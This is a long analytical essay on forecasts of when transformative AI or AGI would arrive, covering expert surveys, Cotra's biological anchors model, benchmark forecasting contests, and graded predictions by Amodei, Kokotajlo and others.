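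The answers depended heavily on the wording. Some respondents were instead asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their average forecast gave this a 50% chance within 122 years, by 2138. Machines that beat people at every task could also do every job, so this date should not be later than the one for tasks, but it was 77 years later. Respondents also gave later dates when Grace's team named a year and asked for a probability than when it named a probability and asked for the year.

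Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022, and 738 of about 4,300 researchers (17%) replied. The forecast date for a 50% chance that machines could do every task moved only from 2061 to 2059, even though GPT-3 had appeared between the surveys. With such a low response rate, the two-year difference could be due to who replied.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen dismissed AI researchers' forecasts altogether, arguing that researchers had no coherent model of how progress happens and did not learn from failed predictions. The 77-year gap supports the first claim, because it shows that many respondents had no settled view for the survey to measure. But researchers' poor forecasts are not evidence for an early date, and Branwen gave no dated probability to compare with theirs.

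### How the biological anchors model works

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) was the most detailed attempt before 2023 to estimate from scaling when transformative AI would arrive. It grew out of discussions with Amodei and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, though Cotra stressed that the conclusions were her own. She asked when a developer might be able to afford the compute to train a "transformative model", meaning a single model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

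#### The compute required

The first step estimates how much compute such a model would need with the methods of 2020. For most of the anchors, the formula is

training compute = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of operations the model performs to process what a person processes in one second. Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the human brain. P is the number of parameters. She used about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. KP^α is the number of training examples. She set α at about 0.8, based largely on the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues. Chinchilla's result later implied an α of about 1.

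H, the horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It is about a second for predicting text and could be years for running a company. If a model needs 10¹⁴ examples and each lasts 100 seconds, training takes 10³² operations, about 300 million times as many as GPT-3 used. If each example lasts three years (about 10⁸ seconds), training takes a million times as many operations as in the 100-second case.

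Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought models trained over short horizons could do a lot of useful work, such as answering customer service calls. But a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection shaped over whole lifetimes, such as learning new skills quickly. Training those abilities might take examples that last years.

She therefore used six anchors, each a different guess at how the brain's computation relates to the compute a model needs. The medians in this table come from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”*.

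| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like computing power, examples of up to 17 minutes | 10³² |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, horizons of years | 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
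| Neural network, long horizon | Examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra gave the three neural network anchors a combined weight of 65%, including 30% for the medium horizon. She gave the genome and evolution anchors 10% each and the lifetime anchor 5%, and kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low.

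#### When someone could afford it

The second step projects three trends:

- The price of compute halves every two and a half years.
- Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- Better methods halve the compute required every two to three years or so, up to a limit.

At Cotra's prices, $1 billion buys about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. By 2050, cheaper compute multiplies that by about 1,000 and higher spending by about 500. If better methods halve the requirement every three years, they contribute another factor of about 300. Together, these give the equivalent of roughly 6 × 10³⁴ operations with 2020 methods, about twice the median requirement for the medium horizon.

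Cotra's full model gave a probability of about 8% that a developer could afford the training run by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. These figures don't estimate whether anyone would have built the AI by then. Cotra thought they were too high for early dates, because of unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and too low for late ones, because researchers would find other routes. She rounded the median to 2050.

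#### The scaling premise

The model's neural network anchors are based on a form of the sufficiency claim, that the largest networks of 2020 would become transformative if developers made them big enough and trained them for long enough. Looking back in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the chance that scaling 2020 methods would work at 80%, given a large but not astronomical amount of compute. The model gave a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050, which implies roughly 59% if scaling worked (0.47 ÷ 0.8). She was therefore less sure about the date than about scaling.

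Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, rejected the model's comparison with biology and expected researchers to find a new approach well before 2050. nostalgebraist thought the elaborate model mainly restated the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the strangest anchors had little effect on the forecast, since the dates barely change if one keeps only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days.

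The estimate of algorithmic progress was a weaker point. Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on it and relied mostly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to reach the same performance had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower pace because researchers can improve on a fixed benchmark more directly than they can improve a model nobody has built yet. This was reasonable, but a small change in an annual rate makes a very large difference over 30 years.

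### Other inputs, other dates

People who put their own numbers into Cotra's model got medians decades apart. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* used superforecasters' predictions from a 2022 tournament and gave a median of about 2090, with a 20% chance by 2050. They expected better methods to cut compute requirements faster than Cotra did, but their forecasts for prices and spending outweighed this. The superforecasters hadn't forecast the compute requirement itself, so the result still depended on Cotra's anchors.

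Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded Apollo Research, argued for earlier dates. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he found 2025 to 2040 the most likely period. He also thought the bio anchors model was overconfident because it used single values for important trends that were uncertain. Another reader adjusted each input and got a median of about 2030, which led a critic to suspect that people chose a date first and then looked for inputs that produced it. The reader replied that working with the model had changed his mind. With different inputs, a forecaster could use the model to defend almost any date from 2030 to 2090.

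In 2020, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%. In 2022 she raised it to 35% and brought her median forward from 2050 to 2040. The main reason was that she had originally imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. A model that automated AI research might not need to learn new skills efficiently, which made short horizons more plausible. She had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

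The ten-year shift therefore doesn't measure how much more confident she had become about one fixed event. She also acknowledged feeling pressure to revise her view too slowly, because a large revision would make her earlier view look unreasonable, and to revise it too far, because most of her friends expected AI soon.

### Confidence in scaling without a date, and the reverse

Branwen was confident about scaling but left the date open, ending the summary of the 2020 essay with the question "sigmoid or singularity?" Amodei later said he was at about 50/50 in 2019. Yudkowsky, by contrast with Branwen, argued for an early date, and his case did not depend on scaling. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* notes that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

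Tom Davidson, also then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when AGI might arrive while saying almost nothing about how it would work. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) treated AI research as a long series of attempts that had all failed since 1956. If the chance of success was 1 in 300 in the first year and fell slightly after each failure, it would be about 1 in 364 after 64 failures, and the chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 would be about 4%. Davidson's central estimate was higher, about 8%, because he also counted the growth in researchers and compute. His range was 1% to 18%.

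In 2020, a contributor to a *Forecasting Thread* on the website LessWrong made two forecasts for AGI, first without assuming the scaling hypothesis and then with it. The first assumed only that AI research was at a random point in its history. Since 64 years had passed without AGI, the median wait was another 64 years, until 2084. The second assumed that current machine learning would scale to AGI and gave a middle range of 2028 to 2045, which the contributor noted was closer to the community forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Most of the disagreement about dates could therefore come from disagreement about the scaling hypothesis.

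### How far apart were they?

The table lists the main estimates in order. Karnofsky's second estimate comes from essays he published in 2021.

| Forecaster | Year | Event | Probability and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence, if no catastrophe | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| Irpan | 2015 | AI matches people at 95% or more of economically valuable work | 10% by 2045, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2070 |
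| Karnofsky | 2016 | Transformative AI | At least 10% by 2036 |
| Grace's survey | 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 10% by 2025, 50% by 2061 |
| Grace's survey | 2016 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2138 |
| OpenAI staff, in Hao | 2020 | AGI | Half the staff thought it likely by about 2035 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | 15% by 2036, 50% by 2050 |
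| Irpan | 2020 | Same as in 2015 | 10% by 2035, 50% by 2045, 90% by 2070 |
| Davidson | 2021 | AI does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost | 8% by 2036 |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | Transformative AI | Over 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060, about 67% by 2100 |
| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040, 60% by 2050 |
| Grace's survey | 2022 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2059 |
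| Superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model | 2022 | A developer can afford to train a transformative model | 20% by 2050, 50% by about 2090 |

The medians run from 2028 for Legg to 2138 for the researchers who were asked about occupations. Cotra's dates, the researchers' dates for tasks and the superforecasters' inputs all fall in between. But the researchers were not always more cautious than the people who took scaling seriously. In 2016 they gave a 10% chance by 2025, while Karnofsky gave at least 10% by 2036 for an event he considered easier to reach. A survey average can show both a fairly high chance of early success and a late median because it mixes people who expect AI within a decade with people who expect it in a century.

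The forecasts also differ partly because they were about different events. An AI that automated AI research but could not cook or lay bricks could meet Cotra's 2022 standard and fail the one in Grace's surveys. Under Karnofsky's definition, even AI-based surveillance or weapons could count as transformative if they changed the world enough. The main AGI question on Metaculus required a system to assemble a complicated model car, so anyone who expected slow progress in robotics had a reason to give a late date whatever they thought about language models.

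Agreement between some of the forecasters is also weaker evidence because they were connected. Amodei advised Karnofsky in 2016 and helped prompt Cotra's report, and Karnofsky, Cotra and Davidson worked at the same foundation. *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023) rated Cotra's model the most compelling of those based on how AI works and Davidson's the best of those based on historical patterns. Cotra's model had given a probability of about 17% by 2036, and Davidson's had given 8%.

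## How have the early forecasts fared?

Most people who forecast AI's scores on hard tests predicted scores that were too low, while the heads of AI companies tended to expect too much too soon. Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs, politics and culture have generally been less accurate than forecasts of its abilities. Few of these forecasts came with probabilities, so it is hard to tell whether the forecasters who were wrong were overconfident or just unlucky.

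### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. One who says 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

High confidence therefore improves a forecaster's score only if it is usually justified. If events given a 0.9 probability happen nine times out of ten, the average score is 0.09. If they happen half the time, it is 0.41, much worse than the score for answering 0.5 to every question.

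Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. One forecast isn't enough to judge it, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% predictions are wrong one time in ten. Ten forecasts are hardly enough. A well-calibrated forecaster has only a 35% chance of getting ten 90% predictions all right, while someone whose 90% predictions come true 70% of the time has a 15% chance of getting at least nine right.

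Many published predictions have no probabilities, which makes their hit rates hard to interpret. The annual State of AI Report graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Whether a 48% hit rate is good depends on how bold the predictions were.

### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics contests, and another, MMLU, of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested how well models identified actions in videos and classified images altered to fool them. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark.

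| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected a score above 50% on MATH as early as 2025, but models reached it in 2022. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express, which explains part of the miss. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, for a forecast without that limit, and its members gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above 50% even in 2026.

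The size of the error in the MATH forecast depended on luck. Steinhardt (2023) writes in *AI forecasting two years in* that a single model, Minerva, raised the record from 7% to 50%. Its makers published the result on the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the record would still have been 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic.

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the second year. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the distributions he had published, so neither surprised him much. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again badly underestimated MMLU. In July 2022 their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. He warned that two results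 were too few to conclude much about any forecaster's skill.

His reasoning is useful evidence about scaling because he published it in advance. He expected most of the gain on MMLU to come from larger general-purpose models, and GPT-4 achieved it with no special training for the test. The MATH score rose by 18 points. He attributes roughly 11 points to GPT-4's size and its larger and better-balanced training, and 8 to extra training on step-by-step solutions, and he subtracts one because GPT-4 had less specialised data. OpenAI had published too little about GPT-4 for anyone to check this breakdown. Still, this is a rare case of someone using scale to predict, a year ahead, roughly how much a particular ability would improve.

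### The 2022 tournament and the Mathematical Olympiad

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast the answers to 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

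| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters averaged 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. If the benchmark figures are the chances of a score at least as high as the real one, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many such questions. On that reading, both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, especially the superforecasters. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95, close to the worst possible, and the experts' was 0.84.

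In a public debate in late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky gave odds on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano, who expected AI to improve smoothly, put the chance below 8%. Yudkowsky, who expected sudden jumps, put it at 16% or more. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). At 8% and 16%, their Brier scores would be 0.85 and 0.71, both worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Yudkowsky thought the result at least twice as likely as Christiano did, which counts in his favour, but one event can't settle whether AI progresses smoothly or in jumps.

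Across all 38 questions, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters. The experts had also expected faster progress in clean energy, and their forecasts there were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts' better forecasts for AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress in their own fields.

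Two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue, beat the typical participant in either group. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but it did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

### Later rounds

Since 2025 the institute has run LEAP, a panel that regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. Todd (2026), a member of the panel, compared its forecasts with the outcomes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He says he expected faster progress than most of the panel but still underestimated it. He forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test,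 he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but a model had scored 53% by the end of 2025.

Most panellists expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. They also underestimated how much people would use AI at work. The typical forecast was that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

Forecasts for 2025 from a separate survey were more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, the test of computer use, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the median was 20 points too low. These forecasters were predicting only one year ahead and had already seen what o3 could do.

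Almost nobody foresaw the progress in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median estimate was about 2054. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. He had given such an event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

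### Amodei's dated predictions

In August 2023 Patel asked Amodei when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei described a model that would seem "basically like a generally well educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. He said, "I think that could happen in two or three years", which meant between August 2025 and August 2026. He added that the main thing that could prevent it was a deliberate slowdown for safety, and that such a model might still be unable to take over AI research or change the economy.

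Amodei's prediction probably came true, at least for written conversations. By 2025 models could discuss almost any academic subject at the level of an educated person, and he had said explicitly that he wasn't promising the abilities they still lacked. But he didn't specify a test or a judge, and someone looking for weaknesses would have found some that a casual user might not have noticed after an hour. He also said only that it "could happen", which isn't a probability, so the prediction can't be given a Brier score.

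Amodei did give rough odds on another question in that interview. He had told the US Senate that models might be able to help with large-scale biological attacks in two or three years, and he told Patel that the chance "could be 50-50". A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved their models into higher categories of biological risk.

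Amodei was less accurate about what models would need to carry out long tasks. He thought they would need RL but not much additional compute, whereas laboratories have since expanded RL enormously.

#### Ninety per cent of the code

On 10 March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. The first deadline passed on 10 September 2025 and the second in March 2026.

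The most careful grading is Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published just over seven months after the prediction. It generously interprets the prediction as being about Anthropic alone. Redwood estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into the company's shared programs. The share was around 90% on a minority of teams. Counting every useful script, including those run once and thrown away, would have brought the company-wide share closer to 90% than to 50%.

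By June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its newly merged production code (Ghosh, 2026, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*). Google's share of new code generated by AI rose from 50% in the autumn of 2025 to 75% in April 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). Respondents to a survey by the software company Sonar estimated that AI had written or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025 (EconoTimes, 2026). A 2026 survey put the AI-generated share of new code at 47% (Cross, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*). Nobody has measured the whole industry, but these figures are well below 90%.

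The prediction therefore did not come true by its deadline on the usual measure, even at Anthropic. Redwood Research suggests treating it as a 65% chance of coming true within six months, which gives a Brier score of 0.42.

Amodei has defended the prediction several times. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams but not all. In February 2026 he told Patel that it had happened "at least at some places", and that people had misread him as saying companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He called the share of lines a model writes "a very weak criterion". A model that writes 90% of the lines may do far less than 90% of an engineer's tasks, and even if a model did all of today's tasks, engineers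 might have new ones.

He is right that the prediction was misread, since he said in the original talk that programmers would still decide what a program should do and how to design it. But that doesn't make the number or the date correct, and those were what most graders checked. Redwood's stronger complaint was that he had called the prediction true when it was probably false, and had never clearly corrected this.

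Some observers judged the forecast less harshly. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a blog post written a year after the talk, says that its author saved the quotation expecting to laugh at it, but found it closer to the truth than expected. Redwood guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, as forecast, engineers' productivity would less than double, since AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

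In January 2026 Amodei made the bolder prediction that AI was six to twelve months away from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That period ends in January 2027.

### Kokotajlo's scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of how AI would develop, over a weekend in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) checked its claims in December 2026 and found that most of the technical ones had held up. Kokotajlo had foreseen that text predictors would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then act as agents. He expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, about 160 times as many as GPT-3, which was about right. He also predicted that by 2023 AI companies would earn enough to pay for training runs costing over $100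 million.

His forecasts about politics and culture mostly failed. He expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided into separate ideological worlds, and AI that changed many people's political views. He now says he was probably wrong about persuasion and that the propaganda was not as bad as he had feared.

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the essay could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years it covered. He had just helped write its successor, *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge. In that scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional company that automates programming early in 2027 and builds superintelligence by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were later.

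Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, has graded the scenario several times by comparing the speed of real progress with the speed the scenario described. If a measure takes twice as long as predicted to reach some level, its pace is 50%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. Giving each prediction equal weight produced 75% or 84%, but almost half of the predictions were about compute, so the graders averaged by category instead.

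The scenario was far too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. It predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. Respondents to the 2025 survey were also too optimistic, forecasting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario's forecast, at an annualized rate of about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The grade for METR's time horizon could be 104% or 66%, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error and did not match the team's model.

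By August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The team had removed older predictions from the list, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. The update also listed some predictions that had clearly failed: China had not merged its AI projects, American companies had weaker security than the scenario described, and survey results on how much the public thought about AI had hardly changed.

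*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, had given a more favorable estimate, putting progress only about a month behind the scenario in September 2025. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. Their calculation relies on METR's study of Anthropic and covers only one part of the scenario.

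### What the sceptics predicted

Sceptics have made fewer dated predictions, and several of those about abilities failed. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted AI's breakthroughs in mathematics in July 2025, as few others did, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", Todd recalls. An earlier forecast by nostalgebraist, that GPT-4 would not be very useful, also failed.

*2025 in AI predictions* records a narrower prediction that Jessica Taylor made in 2023. Models then had trouble with a word puzzle that asked for exactly 20 words, with certain words appearing two or three times in a row. Taylor thought that models might solve that puzzle by 2025, but that they would probably still fail at a similar one that is easy for people. Taylor later marked the prediction false, writing "I underestimated LLM progress, especially from reasoning models."

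People who doubted the boldest promises did better. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five well-known predictions by August 2026, and the Olympiad gold medal was the only hit. The misses were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021;
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025;
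- Amodei's, about 90% of code.

The ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't apply to AI forecasts in general.

### Did the errors run in one direction?

Since 2021, forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low much more often than too high. The exceptions include SWE-bench Verified and the altered images in Steinhardt's contest. But the low forecasts for MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problem are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. All four are mathematics, and anyone who underestimated how well models would learn to reason about problems with checkable answers would have missed them all.

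Older evidence is less one-sided. A comment on *Personal forecasting retrospective* cites an earlier analysis of Metaculus forecasts that found weak signs that the community had overestimated AI progress.

Company leaders have usually erred in the opposite direction, by predicting progress too early. Todd suggests as a rule of thumb that what they said would take six months took between six and 18. Amodei's prediction about code may fit near the slow end of that range. Fifteen months after he gave a deadline of three to six months, Anthropic was reporting "more than 80%".

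Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He expected progress, which had sped up in 2024, to slow partway back to the old trend, but it didn't. He also misjudged low scores. On a test where scores grow by a steady multiple, a rise from 2% to 4% looks like almost nothing but is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that both groups on the LEAP panel raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

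### Abilities and their effects

Economic forecasts have a mixed record, and those about revenue were too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* projected that its leading company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

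Most forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. This was an easier prediction, since assuming no change had beaten most participants in the 2022 tournament, though that assumption fails when something does change.

The people who predicted large effects on particular jobs were too early. Hinton's forecast about radiologists depended not only on software that could read scans, but also on hospitals buying it, regulators approving it, and radiologists having no other duties. Forecasters can extend a graph of test scores, but they have no comparable graph for the decisions of hospitals or voters. Nardo argues that forecasting AI will get harder because politics and economics increasingly determine what happens.

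### Which forecasts people remember

Kokotajlo's essay is famous because so much of it came true. If 200 people each independently wrote a scenario with a 2% chance of being roughly right, there would be a 98% chance that at least one was, and people would quote that one five years later. *AI 2027* is better evidence of skill, because readers already knew who Kokotajlo was and could follow the scenario from the day he published it. Tournaments avoid this selection effect altogether by fixing the questions and participants in advance and counting every answer.

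Grades also depend on how broadly a prediction is read. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks down a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, about how secret AI models would become. The scorecard's author concedes that the prediction would be correct if it covered only the very best models.

Forecasting errors look more one-sided than they are, because forecasts that are too slow can be proved wrong early, while those that are too fast can't be proved wrong until their dates arrive. Researchers who expected a Millennium problem to last until 2054 are already wrong, but anyone who wrongly expects some other breakthrough in 2030 won't be proved wrong for another four years. This bias doesn't affect questions with a fixed date, such as Steinhardt's, and most of his forecasters' errors were also underestimates.

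Forecasters who were accurate on settled questions may not be accurate on bigger ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions in the 2022 tournament and their beliefs about the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100.

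## How did Amodei's confidence go from 50% to 90%, and is it justified?

Amodei says he gave scaling a 50% chance in 2019, and by 2026 he gave it a 90% chance within ten years. Models' progress over those seven years made a large increase reasonable, and 90% is defensible, if a little high. His predictions of earlier dates deserve less trust because he and Anthropic have stated them with very different degrees of confidence, once within the same month.

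### What he has said

- 2019, as he recalled it in February 2026: he told Patel that scaling was then "a 50/50 thing", though he thought it much likelier than other people did.
- October 2024: in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but that there were "also ways it could take much longer".
- February 2025: after an AI summit in Paris, Anthropic published a statement dating the country of geniuses "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)".
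- March 2025: Anthropic (2025) told the White House that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The same submission said it "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. On its web page about the submission, Anthropic wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".
- January 2026: in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei saw "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and "a very strong chance" in the next few.
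- February 2026: he told Patel he was "at 90%" on a country of geniuses within ten years. Later in the interview he said "99%, 95%". He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three.
- June 2026: Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called powerful AI likely if the scaling laws continued "for only a year or two longer".

He seems to have given no new probability since then. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him hoping that a slowdown would allow "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", so in September he evidently still thought those levels were close.

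There seems to be no public record of Amodei's 50% estimate from 2019. The closest evidence is a staff vote, reported by Hao in 2020, in which half of OpenAI bet that AGI was likely within 15 years. A 50% estimate would not have been unusual there, but the vote doesn't show what Amodei thought.

### Do the figures fit together?

One way to compare forecasts with different deadlines is to assume that the chance of success is the same every year. If it is 50% within three years, the chance within t years is

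1 − 0.5^(t/3).

The table applies this to both versions of Amodei's hunch, counting from February 2026.

| Country of geniuses by | If 50% within two years | If 50% within three years |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 48% | 35% |
| End of 2030 | 82% | 68% |
| February 2036 | 97% | 90% |

The ten-year figures fit the hunch well. The three-year version gives the 90% Amodei stated first, and the two-year version gives 97%, between the 95% and 99% he stated later. But 99% conflicts with his remark that unpredictable events alone might limit anyone to 95%.

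Neither version makes arrival by 2030 "almost certain". The yearly chance doesn't have to stay constant, and Amodei expects it to rise as AI speeds up AI research. Even so, if he gave 50% by February 2029 and 90% by the end of 2030, the yearly chance would have to jump from 21% to about 58% after that February, then drop to zero after 2030, because he also gave 90% for the whole period to 2036.

The simplest explanation is that Amodei's "almost certainly" expressed less confidence than it seemed to. If he meant 95%, he had become less confident by his February 2026 interview, when he gave a lower probability for a later deadline. But a month before that interview, he wrote that his confidence in the trajectory of AI had grown over time.

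Anthropic's submission has a similar problem. Redwood Research thinks the phrase "will be built during this Administration" implies a probability of perhaps 80% by January 2029. Eleven months later, Amodei said his hunch was about 50% for almost the same date. Redwood also noticed that Anthropic's web page attributed a firm expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, which had only described what could happen. On the whole, Amodei and Anthropic used their firmest language when urging governments to act and were more careful when asked for a number.

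### The missing 10%

Amodei attributed half of his remaining 10% doubt to events that could delay everything by ten years, such as turmoil inside several AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the factories where most advanced chips are made. He attributed the other half to tasks that nobody can check quickly.

Allowing 5% for outside shocks seems low if the world is exposed to them for ten years, because that is only about 0.5% a year for all such disasters combined. But if the country of geniuses is likely to arrive within three years, only a shock in those years could stop it, and 5% allows about 1.7% a year.

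His list also leaves out a deliberate slowdown, which he named in 2023 as the main threat to his forecast and asked for in September 2026. A pause of a year or two would hardly affect a ten-year forecast, but it could easily make the three-year hunch wrong. A long halt, such as one governments might impose after a serious accident, should be counted in the 10% chance that the ten-year forecast is wrong.

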